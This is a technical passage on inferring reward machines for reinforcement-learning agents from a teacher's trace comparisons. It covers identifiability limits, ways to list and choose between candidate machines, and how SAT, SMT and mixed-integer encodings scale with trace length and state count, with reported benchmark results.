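Smaller machines also have practical advantages. A person can read a three-state table and notice that it rewards the wrong thing. An agent trained on a smaller machine has less to learn, because it has to learn what to do in every combination of environment state and machine state. In a block-stacking task from Shehab and colleagues with 60 arrangements of the blocks, a three-state machine gives 180 combinations and a four-state machine gives 240.

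### The case against

With few comparisons, a small machine may fit any answers the teacher gives. A transition table with n states has n|Σ| rewards, where |Σ| is the number of labels. If the difference vectors of the comparisons are linearly independent, the equation Dr = t has a solution for every t. Some choice of rewards then produces any given pattern of answers. A one-state machine with three labels can fit any answers to three such comparisons, so its agreement with them is not evidence that the task needs no memory.

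The running example has this problem too. The two-state delivery machine gives a reward of 1 for each b that directly follows an a. Under its transitions, the difference vectors for ab ≻ ba and abab ≻ ab are linearly independent, so the same transitions would have fitted the opposite answers with different rewards. The comparisons rule out a one-state machine, but they provide no evidence for these particular transitions.

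Shehab and colleagues give an example in which the smallest machine is too small, although their learner observes an optimal agent's behaviour instead of comparisons. A robot must stack blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, without passing through arrangement d. The true machine has four states, including one for success and one for failure. The robot acts at random after either outcome, so its later behaviour doesn't distinguish them, and a three-state machine also fits. A comparison between a successful run and one that passed through d would at least show which run the teacher prefers.

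### Two machines that fit the same answers

Even when two states are enough, the answers may not determine which two-state machine is right. Here is another machine for the running example, which we can call the pickup machine:

| State | on a | on b |
|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | pay 1, go to q1 | pay 0, stay |
| q1 | pay 1, stay | pay 1, stay |

This machine gives a reward of 0 until the first a and then 1 at every step, whatever labels follow. Its transitions differ from the delivery machine's only in that, after an a, the label b keeps it in q1 instead of returning it to the start.

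| | Delivery machine | Pickup machine |
|---|---|---|
| Return of ab | 1 | 2 |
| Return of ba | 0 | 1 |
| Return of abab | 2 | 4 |
| Return of aa | 0 | 2 |
| Best traces of four labels | abab | all eight that start with a |

Both machines satisfy ab ≻ ba and abab ≻ ab. The delivery machine also ranks ab above aa, while the pickup machine ranks them equally. If a stands for picking up coffee and b for reaching the office, an agent trained on the delivery machine makes two deliveries in four steps. An agent trained on the pickup machine might do the same, but it could also earn the same return with aaaa, never visiting the office. Both machines have the minimum number of states, so the search could produce either.

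### What comparisons of returns leave open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) studies what remains unknown about a reward function even with unlimited data. Some of this ambiguity is harmless because the reward functions it leaves possible all have the same optimal policies. Three kinds of change to a reward machine can leave every comparison the same.

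Multiplying every reward by a constant c > 0 leaves every trace comparison unchanged. It also multiplies every policy's expected return by c, so the optimal policies stay the same.

Comparisons between traces of equal length L can't reveal whether a constant k has been added to every reward, because both returns gain the same amount, k(1 + γ + … + γᴸ⁻¹), with or without discounting. Adding k leaves the optimal policies unchanged if all the agent's episodes have the same length, or if they never end and γ is below 1. It may change them if the agent can prolong an episode, as in the earlier example of a task that ends at a goal.

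The running example compares traces of different lengths, but this only limits which constant k can be added to every reward. With k added, the delivery machine gives ab a return of 1 + 2k and abab a return of 2 + 4k, so abab still ranks higher for any k above −½. The answers are therefore consistent with a machine that, with k = 1, gives a reward of 1 for each step that does nothing useful and 2 for a delivery.

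**Potential terms.** Give each state q a number Φ(q), called its potential, and change each reward to

r(q,σ) + γΦ(δ(q,σ)) − Φ(q).

The intermediate terms cancel, as they did for final outcomes, so the return of a trace of length L changes by γᴸΦ(end) − Φ(start). Every trace starts in the same state. If two traces also end in the same state, and they have equal length or γ = 1, their returns change by the same amount, so the comparison between them stays the same.

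For example, if the start state of the delivery machine has potential 0 and the state after an a has potential 1, then without discounting the new machine gives a reward of 1 for picking up coffee and nothing for delivering it. Every trace that ends in b finishes in the start state, so comparisons between such traces can't determine which of the two events earns the reward. The running example rules out the new machine only because ba ends in the other state. The example still allows that state to have a potential of ½, which splits the reward equally between pickup and delivery.

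Skalse and colleagues credit Ng and colleagues with the 1999 result that potential terms preserve optimal policies. Their setting has discounted, infinite trajectories, where the term γᴸΦ(end) vanishes. If an episode can stop, the potential must be 0 in every state where the episode may end, or the agent may aim for a final state with high potential. In a three-step episode, aba is the only optimal trace under the machine that rewards pickups, although its last pickup leaves no time for a delivery. Under the original machine, aba ties with abb, aab and bab.

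A finite set of traces can also leave some transitions unconstrained. In the delivery machine, none of the three traces in the running example takes the a-transition from the state reached after an a. The solver can therefore give that transition a reward of 100, and the optimal policy would then be to pick up coffee forever.

Comparisons also show only the order of returns, which isn't enough to decide whether a gamble is worth taking. The delivery machine ranks all traces in the same order as a machine that gives a reward of 1 for the first delivery and 2 for each later one. One certain delivery is worth 1 under both machines. But a 40% chance of two deliveries, with nothing otherwise, is worth 0.8 under the delivery machine and 1.2 under the other, so only an agent using the other machine would choose the gamble over the certain delivery. Skalse and colleagues similarly warn that noiseless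 comparisons are insufficient in environments with randomness.

A teacher who makes mistakes can provide more information than one who doesn't. If the probability of each answer follows the standard logistic model, how often the teacher prefers one trace to another reveals the size of the difference in return. Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. A solver that treats each answer as a hard constraint doesn't use this information. The teacher could also compare gambles over traces. If the answers follow expected return, they determine the reward function up to rescaling, potential terms with equal potential in all starting states, and changes to unreachable transitions, all of which are harmless in the infinite-trajectory setting.

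### Listing the other solutions

A learner can find out how ambiguous its answers are by listing all the smallest machines, as with pass/fail data, using a *blocking clause* to forbid each set of transitions it has already found. For the delivery machine, with the start state numbered 1, the clause is

¬y(a,1,2) ∨ ¬y(b,1,1) ∨ ¬y(a,2,2) ∨ ¬y(b,2,1).

The pickup machine satisfies this clause because y(b,2,1) is false in it, so the solver can return its transitions next. The learner repeats the process until the formula becomes unsatisfiable. In the running example, this produces 12 transition tables, or 10 if unused transitions must be loops.

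On the summed-reward reading, the blocking clause should mention only the transitions. If it also forbade the exact rewards, the solver could keep returning almost the same machine with one reward changed by a tiny amount. But blocking the transitions also skips machines that have the same transitions and importantly different rewards. For example, the pickup machine's rewards also fit the running example on the delivery machine's transitions, and they again tie ab with aa. The learner therefore has to explore the possible rewards separately for each transition table, for example by finding the largest and smallest difference in return between two traces under a bound on the rewards.

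Ulyantsev and colleagues found every smallest automaton faster by using an incremental solver, which keeps its state when it receives a new clause. On pass/fail problems with ten-state targets and 50 strings, this took an average of 7.8 seconds, compared with 206 seconds when they restarted the solver after each solution.

A large number of solutions can warn the learner that the smallest consistent machine may be wrong, but copies that differ only in state numbering have to be discounted first. In a task where a robot patrols four rooms in order, Shehab and colleagues found six solutions, all of them the true machine with its states renumbered. In the task with the bad block arrangement, they found more than 1,000 four-state solutions. Each machine can appear at most six times, so at least 167 of these differed by more than numbering. In later work, Shehab and colleagues also infer the event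 label of each environment state. Renaming the labels then creates further copies, some of which they remove by fixing the label of one state in advance.

### Asking about the difference

If two solutions disagree about a pair of traces, the learner can ask the teacher to compare that pair. The delivery and pickup machines disagree about ab and aa. Two states are enough to fit any answer, since the delivery machine ranks ab higher, the pickup machine ranks the two equally, and raising the delivery machine's reward for a second consecutive a to 2 makes aa rank higher.

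If the teacher prefers ab, the pickup machine is ruled out, but a machine with the same transitions and different rewards can still fit all three answers. In q1 it gives a reward of 1 for every b and 0 for every a, and in q0 it gives no reward. This machine rewards every office visit after the first pickup, even without new coffee, so it ranks abb above ab, whereas the delivery machine ranks them equally.

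If the teacher now says that abb and ab tie, the pickup machine's transitions can't fit the answers. The tie forces the reward for b in q1 to be 0. The preference for abab over ab then requires a positive reward for a in q1, while the preference for ab over aa requires a negative one. Nine of the 12 transition tables remain, however, and one of them can fit all four answers while giving a reward of 2 for going straight to the office without coffee. A sensible next question would be how b compares with the empty trace.

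Questions on which all the smallest machines agree don't help the learner choose between them, but an unexpected answer would show that the task needs more states. A learner that only asks about disagreements between two-state machines may take longer to discover that two states are too few.

Some disagreements don't need a question because they make no difference to behaviour. If the environment is known, Skalse and colleagues provide an exact test. Let R₁ and R₂ be two reward functions over the same combined states of environment and machine. They have the same optimal policies if and only if some function Ψ satisfies

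E[R₂ + γΨ(next state)] ≤ Ψ(state)

for every state and action, with equality exactly for the actions that are optimal under R₁. Here E is the average over possible next states, and Ψ acts as the value function for R₂. To compare two machines with different transitions, the learner can run both alongside the environment, so that each combined state includes a state of each machine.

### Held-out answers and secondary objectives

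A learner can also hold back some comparisons and check whether the machine predicts them. If a machine gets 59 random held-out comparisons right, its error rate is unlikely to be above 5%, because a machine with a higher error rate would get them all right with a probability below 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. This result applies only to pairs like those in the test. If all the traces have equal length, no number of held-out comparisons will reveal that the machine adds the wrong constant to every step's reward.

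An agent looks for the trace with the highest return, which may be unlike any trace in the data. A useful check is therefore to train an agent on the proposed machine and ask the teacher to compare its run with a good run from the data. If an agent trained on the pickup machine produces aaaa, a comparison with abab will expose the problem. Hsiung and colleagues measured the loss in reward for agents trained on REMAP's machines. This loss is closer to what a user cares about than accuracy on test sequences, but measuring it requires the true rewards, which a user with only comparisons doesn't have.

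If several machines still fit, a secondary objective can choose between them. After finding the smallest number of states, the solver fixes that number and minimises something else, such as the number of distinct rewards. Minimising distinct rewards doesn't help in the running example, because the delivery and pickup machines both use only 0 and 1. Minimising the number of nonzero rewards favours the delivery machine, which has one, over the pickup machine, which has three. In MaxSMT, this means adding a soft constraint r(i,σ) = 0 for every state and label.

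The machine that rewards every office visit after the first pickup also has only one nonzero reward. It is ruled out only because the teacher judged ab and abb equal. A secondary objective can make the machine tidier and easier to inspect, but it expresses the designer's preference, and the designer should say so.

### Two meanings of "smallest"

The smallest machine consistent with the answers may have fewer states than the smallest machine equivalent to the teacher's target. Rahmani and Fu make this distinction for preference automata. If the target has at most k states, some automaton with at most k states fits every sample drawn from it. But finding such an automaton doesn't show that the target is that small. The solver's minimum is therefore only a lower bound on the target's size. New answers can raise this bound, but the minimum alone doesn't show when it has reached the target's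 size.

To close this gap, the learner needs an equivalence query, as REMAP and QUINTIC assume, or a sample that is known to be sufficient. On the final-outcome reading, a bound on the target's size is enough to describe such a sample. Suppose the target and the learner's machine each have at most N states. Running them side by side produces at most N² pairs of states, and each reachable pair can be reached by a trace of at most N² − 1 labels. So if the machines rank any two traces differently, they also rank some two traces of at most that length differently. For N = 5, the limit is 24 labels. With two possible labels, there are about 33.5 million traces within that limit, so nobody could compare them all.

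The same argument doesn't work for summed rewards because the ranking also depends on totals that can grow without limit. For behavioural data, however, Shehab and colleagues obtain a finite limit on sequence length. If the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u states, the learner only needs the agent's policy after label sequences of length up to |S|u². In any longer sequence, the environment, the true machine and the learned machine must repeat a combination of states, so the learner can cut out the loop. For the patrol task, with 16 squares and four machine states, the limit is 256. In practice, a length of 6 was enough to make every solution a renumbered copy of the same machine.

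"Equivalent" can mean that two machines give the same returns, rank traces the same way or, as in the work of Shehab and colleagues, lead to the same optimal behaviour in a given environment. The smallest machine may depend on which of these the user wants. Equivalence in behaviour also depends on the environment. If a building's layout forced a robot to alternate between collecting coffee and visiting the office, the delivery and pickup machines would produce the same behaviour. In a building that let the robot stay at the coffee machine, only the delivery machine would give it a reason to leave.

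## How solving cost grows with trace length, comparisons and states

Long traces can distinguish machines that short ones cannot, but they also make the solver's formula larger. The solver's running time can grow faster than the formula.

### Counting the formula

Let N be the number of nodes in the prefix tree, n the number of states and k the number of labels. Suppose a teacher has compared 200 traces of 50 events each, the traces share almost no beginnings, and the solver is looking for a machine with five states and eight labels. The tree then has about 10,000 nodes. (The exact maximum is 9,673, because eight labels allow only 8 prefixes of length one and 64 of length two.)

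| Part of the formula | Count | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Location variables x(v,i) | nN | 50,000 |
| Transition variables y(σ,i,j) | kn² | 200 |
| Agreement clauses and their converses | about 2Nn² | 500,000 |
| Clauses for at most one state per prefix | Nn(n − 1)/2 | 100,000 |
| Return variables ρ(v) | N | 10,000 |
| Conditional equations for returns | about nN | 50,000 |
| Unknown rewards r(i,σ) | kn | 40 |

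The third row includes the converse clauses, which Ulyantsev and colleagues list as part of Heule and Verwer's encoding. Without them, it halves.

Trace length affects these counts only through N. Using traces of 100 events doubles the value in every row that contains N, but the number of possible transition tables stays at 5⁴⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁷. Adding a sixth state increases the number of agreement clauses by only 44% but raises the number of tables to 6⁴⁸, about 2.5 billion times as many. With five states, adding a ninth label adds 25 transition variables and multiplies the number of tables by 3,125.

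The formula grows linearly with trace length only if the number of traces stays fixed. If the data contain every possible trace up to some length, N grows exponentially with that length. With eight labels, the tree has 37,449 nodes at length 5 and 299,593 at length 6.

A comparison between two traces already in the tree adds few constraints. On the summed-reward reading, 1,000 such comparisons add 1,000 inequalities. On the final-outcome reading, they add 25,000 clauses, and on the acceptance reading they add 1,000 clauses plus 2,000 to link the 200 traces to their verdicts. But a single new trace of 50 events can add 2,500 agreement clauses and 250 equations. Many comparisons are redundant. A strict ranking of 200 traces contains 19,900 pairs, but the 199 inequalities between neighbours in the ranking imply all the others.

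### Why solving time can grow faster

Checking a finished machine takes one step per event, so trying all 5⁴⁰ transition tables would take time roughly proportional to N × 5⁴⁰. Solvers avoid most of that work by learning from conflicts. A conflict that involves t transitions rules out 1/nᵗ of the tables, so conflicts that involve fewer transitions rule out more.

When both labels loop on the start state, the comparison ab ≻ ba produces a conflict that involves two transitions, so with five states it rules out one transition table in 25. A trace of 50 events may use all 40 of the machine's transitions, and a conflict that depends on all of them rules out a single table. Until the solver has chosen most of those transitions, the trace's return could be almost anything, so a comparison does little to help the solver rule out a line of search.

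Long sums also lead to long explanations of conflicts in an SMT solver. By Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets, a contradiction among strict comparisons over 40 unknown rewards needs at most 41 of those comparisons. But each comparison can involve 100 steps, so the explanation can contain up to 4,100 conditional equations. The learned clause may then contain thousands of location variables, even though at most 40 transitions determined them all.

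In a mixed-integer solver, the difficulty is instead that slack in the relaxation adds up along each trace. While the relaxation splits prefixes between states, the big-M inequalities leave a slack of B, the bound on the rewards, at each step. With B = 1 and every reward set to 0, two traces of 50 events can have relaxed returns of 49 and −49 (the first step is exact because the start state is fixed). A comparison requires a gap of only 1, so the relaxation seldom shows that a comparison fails until the solver has fixed the state of nearly every prefix of both traces.

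A SAT solver has to add the rewards in binary. If rewards are 0 or 1, a trace of 50 events can have a return of up to 50, which takes six bits. Each tree edge then needs about 42 clauses for the addition and ten to select the reward. Doubling the trace length to 100 events also adds a seventh bit to the returns, so the formula slightly more than doubles.

For all three solvers, the hardest step is usually proving that no machine with n − 1 states satisfies the constraints, where n is the number of states in the smallest machine that does. If n is five, the solver must rule out all 4³², or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, four-state tables.

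| | SAT | SMT | Mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints for returns, 50 events | about 520,000 clauses | 50,000 conditional equations | 100,000 inequalities |
| The same, 100 events | about 1.2 million clauses | 100,000 conditional equations | 200,000 inequalities |
| Difficulty with long traces | long chains of binary additions | long explanations of conflicts | slack that builds up at each step |
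| Rewards that a refutation covers | those in the chosen finite set | all rational rewards | those within the bound B, subject to rounding |

On this reasoning, SMT is the most natural choice for long traces, because the equations stay exact and compact and the refutation covers the most machines. This argument is based on the structure of the formulas, and another solver could do better on a particular data set.

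### Making the prefix tree smaller

The designer can reduce N by choosing traces that branch late. If the 200 traces share their first 40 events, the tree has at most about 1,700 nodes, less than a fifth of the original. But the reward for the shared part then cancels when two returns are compared, so the comparisons constrain those early rewards only if the same transitions occur again later.

Collapsing repeated labels also reduces solving time. A detector that reports the robot's room at every step might produce "A, A, A, B, B" when only the order "A, B" matters. Shehab and colleagues call a machine *non-stuttering* if repeating a label leaves its state unchanged. In such a machine, both sequences end in the same state, so the learner can keep only the shortest of several equivalent examples. In the patrol task, this cut the number of label-sequence pairs that must end in different states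 from 168,341 to 7,264, and the SAT time from 6.97 seconds to 0.81. Shehab and colleagues report a larger gain in the time needed to encode the pairs.

When rewards are summed, collapsing repeated labels preserves the states but may change the return. Both two-state machines from the previous section are non-stuttering. The delivery machine gives ab and abb the same return, 1, because the second b earns nothing. The pickup machine gives them returns of 2 and 3, so a learner that replaced abb with ab would lose a difference that a comparison may depend on.

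There is a way to keep the difference. If a run of m copies of σ moves the machine from i to j, it contributes

r(i,σ) + (m − 1) r(j,σ).

One edge can represent the first σ in a run of m, and another the m − 1 repeats, so a trace of 30 a's followed by 20 b's needs four edges instead of 50. With a known discount factor, the sum of the repeated steps' discount weights replaces m − 1. The learner can drop the repeats only if it also requires them to have zero reward.

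The non-stuttering condition has to be true of the task. Under the final-outcome reading, if a teacher prefers aa to a, no non-stuttering machine of any size can reproduce this preference, since both traces end in the same state. The upward search would then add states forever.

### Giving the solver less at a time

A learner can start by encoding only a few comparisons, use the solver to find a machine, run all the traces through that machine and add only the comparisons it violates. In the worked example, this check takes about 10,000 steps, which is negligible compared with the search. Traces that appear only in comparisons the learner never adds need no nodes.

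Adding comparisons only when the current machine violates them doesn't weaken the proof of minimality. If no four-state machine fits a subset of the comparisons, none fits the full list, and the final machine has been checked against every comparison. In the worst case, the learner adds them all after many solver calls. It seems sensible to add violated comparisons between short traces first, because their conflicts involve fewer transitions. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, describe a similar practice in several earlier learners, which infer a new reward machine only when the current one fails to explain a trace.

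The learner can also separate the search for transitions from the choice of rewards. A SAT solver finds a transition table, and a linear programme with 40 unknown rewards and one row per comparison checks whether any rewards fit. If none do, Gordan's theorem gives a combination of comparisons that cannot all hold under that table. The learner then adds a clause that forbids using all the transitions in those comparisons' traces together, because any other table that contained them all would have the same contradiction.

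In the running example, the SAT solver might first return the two-state table in which every label loops. The linear programme then has no solution, and the resulting clause, ¬y(a,1,1) ∨ ¬y(b,1,1), leaves only the 12 tables that have suitable rewards.

An SMT solver alternates between Boolean search and arithmetic in much the same way, but its learned clauses may refer to tree nodes. Here each clause contains at most 40 transition variables, and the linear programme needs no return variable for each node. But the SAT solver gets no information about the rewards until it proposes a complete table. If most conflicts involve nearly all the transitions, it may have to propose an enormous number of tables. Shehab and colleagues avoid this loop because their data constrain the transitions directly.

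Other learners fix a maximum number of states instead of trying successively larger numbers. According to Parac and colleagues, a 2019 method by Toro Icarte and colleagues, who treated reward-machine learning as discrete optimisation, did this. Parac and colleagues also fix the maximum in their own learner, which works with uncertain event labels and minimises the length of the machine's rules plus a penalty for each example the machine fails to explain. Starting with few states and adding more until a solution is found would stop too early here, because a small machine that leaves some examples unexplained is penalised but still accepted as a solution.

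The same problem arises with soft comparisons. A one-state machine always satisfies the hard constraints, so satisfiability is no longer a reason to stop adding states. The designer has to limit the number of violated comparisons or penalise each extra state.

### Why shared endings are harder to merge

A prefix tree stores shared beginnings once but stores the same ending many times. For pass/fail data, *DFAMiner* (Dell'Erba, Li and Schewe, 2024) removes this duplication before calling the SAT solver. Working from the leaves back towards the root, it merges two nodes if they have the same status (pass, fail or unlabelled) and the same successors.

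DFAMiner merges branches as it reads the traces, without first building the whole tree. It reads them in alphabetical order, so once a new trace branches away from the previous one, no later trace can extend the abandoned branch, and the tool can merge it immediately. The result is the smallest automaton that represents exactly the labelled traces and leaves everything else unlabelled.

Different traces reach a merged node, so the node can correspond to several states of the machine. This causes no problem for pass/fail labels, because every trace that reaches a passing node has to pass, and so every state that corresponds to the node has to accept. The encoding only has to leave out the clauses that limit each node to at most one state.

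A merged node cannot have a single variable for the return so far, because the traces that reach it may have earned different amounts. Suppose a teacher prefers abab to bbab. The delivery machine gives them returns of 2 and 1, which is consistent with that preference. Both traces end in ab, so merging their endings gives them the same final node. The comparison then requires that node's return variable to exceed itself by 1, so the formula is unsatisfiable for every machine size.

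Comparisons also refer to particular traces, which makes merging nodes a problem even without sums. Meng, An and colleagues (2025) met a related problem in *Efficient Decomposition Identification of Deterministic Finite Automata from Examples*, which looks for several small automata that together describe a task. All the automata must accept a passing trace, but only one needs to reject a failing trace, and different automata may reject different ones. Merging nodes removes the distinction between failing traces. When they used DFAMiner's smallest automaton directly, the solver sometimes returned solutions that contradicted the data, so they kept a separate node for every prefix of a failing trace and merged only the rest.

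Summed rewards do permit a different kind of sharing. Let V(e,i) be the total reward for reading the remaining events e from state i. The empty ending has value 0 from every state, and for each label σ the solver requires

if y(σ,i,j), then V(σe,i) = r(i,σ) + V(e,j).

The return of a complete trace w is V(w,1). This adapts the recursion over suffixes that Ferreira and colleagues use for weighted automata to a deterministic machine. Two traces with the same ending can share the variables for that ending, because V(e,i) doesn't include anything earned earlier. The encoding needs no location variables or agreement clauses, but it needs n² equations for each distinct ending instead of n for each prefix. In the worked example, it needs 250,000 conditional equations if the traces share no endings, compared with 50,000 for the prefix encoding. With five states, the number of equations falls only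 if the traces have less than a fifth as many distinct endings as distinct prefixes.

### Measured sizes and times

Dell'Erba and colleagues compared DFAMiner with DFA-Inductor, which builds on work by Ulyantsev and colleagues and uses the ordinary prefix tree. They generated 100 random pass/fail problems for each target size. Each problem had two labels and 50 traces per target state. The table gives the average node counts and times, with a limit of 1,200 seconds per problem.

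| Target states | Nodes in prefix tree | Nodes after merging | DFA-Inductor: seconds (solved) | DFAMiner: seconds (solved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 549 | 207 | 0.12 (100%) | 0.02 (100%) |
| 8 | 1,097 | 389 | 3.57 (100%) | 1.25 (100%) |
| 10 | 1,349 | 461 | 50.9 (100%) | 16.8 (100%) |
| 12 | 1,643 | 559 | 399.5 (96%) | 162.4 (100%) |
| 14 | 1,930 | 648 | 1,125.6 (19%) | 861.1 (69%) |
| 16 | 2,196 | 726 | 1,188.2 (1%) | 1,164.0 (5%) |

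Between eight and twelve states, the prefix tree grows by half and the estimated formula size, 2Nn², rises by a factor of 3.4, but DFA-Inductor's average time rises by a factor of at least 112. The number of traces also increases with the target size, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of states. Still, the formula grows far too little to explain the increase in time. Merging has a steadier effect. At ten states, it cuts both the number of nodes and the time to about a third, but at 16 states DFAMiner solves only 5% of the problems.

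A second experiment varied trace length. The data were all the words of a given length that pass or fail a rule about repeated symbols. The rule comes from parity games, a type of two-player game on a graph. With six symbols, the prefix tree grew from 199,397 nodes at length 7 to 20.7 million at length 10, while DFAMiner's merged version grew from 1,279 nodes to 2,533. From length 8 onwards, each increase of one in word length added exactly 363 nodes to the merged version. The prefix tree no longer fitted in memory at length 11, but the merged version had 4,711 nodes at length 16. By then there were more than 200 billion labelled words, and generating them had become the bottleneck.

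These savings depend on treating many traces alike. For five symbols and length 10, the prefix tree has 3.37 million nodes and DFAMiner's version has 747. The version by Meng and colleagues, which keeps failing traces apart, has 443,763. An encoding that had to keep every compared trace apart would save still less.

Even this partial merging let Meng and colleagues solve many more problems. They tested 1,090 problems with four labels, each requiring a search for four automata at once. The earlier prefix-tree method solved 85 and ran out of memory on 981, while their method solved all 1,090 within the limits of 15 GB and ten minutes. On problems that took both methods at least five seconds, their method was between 1.4 and 80.3 times faster. The problems differed in maximum trace length, number of examples and number of subtasks, so the overall figures don't isolate the effect of length.

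In 2025, Shehab and colleagues learned reward machines from an agent's policy rather than from trace comparisons. They added a hallway to the patrol task, which lengthened the shortest label sequence that reaches the machine's last state from ABC to AHBHC. They also used sequences of up to nine labels instead of six, and the SAT solving time with collapsed labels rose from 0.81 to 2.86 seconds. Their two block-stacking tasks took about half a second each. The environments differed as well as the sequence lengths, so these times don't show how solving time grows with length alone.

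Their 2026 experiments come closer to one. Shehab and colleagues also had to infer which label belongs to each of the 16 grid squares. At depth 9 (paths of up to nine squares), there were 382,000 paths and about 414 million pairs that had to end in different machine states. Storing the pairs took 24.76 GB. The solver received only 5,000 random pairs for each square where the paths ended, but still took 7,159 seconds on average.

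A second method began with all the data at depth 6, which left 1,152 solutions. It then searched for pairs of longer paths that about half of a sample of those solutions put in the same state and the other half put in different states. If the agent's behaviour showed that the states must differ, the pair ruled out about half the sample. At depth 13, the method had stored only 292,000 pairs, and in nearly all trials the remaining 36 solutions were renamed copies of the true machine.

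The SAT solver took 2,417 seconds in total, 2,350 of them on the initial problem at depth 6. Going seven steps deeper took only about 67 more seconds of solving, because the learner added a few informative pairs to an existing formula instead of encoding every longer path. Finding those pairs took another 1,128 seconds. The total time was about half that of the exhaustive method, which stopped at depth 9.

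DFAMiner's parity experiment and the work of Meng and colleagues vary trace length, but they use pass/fail labels instead of comparisons of returns. The 2026 experiments of Shehab and colleagues also vary trace length, but they use policies. QUINTIC's solver times come from comparisons of returns, but Hsiung and colleagues vary the target machine and the value function, and the learner chooses its own traces. The scaling tables of Shah and colleagues give the number of questions to the teacher, not solving time.
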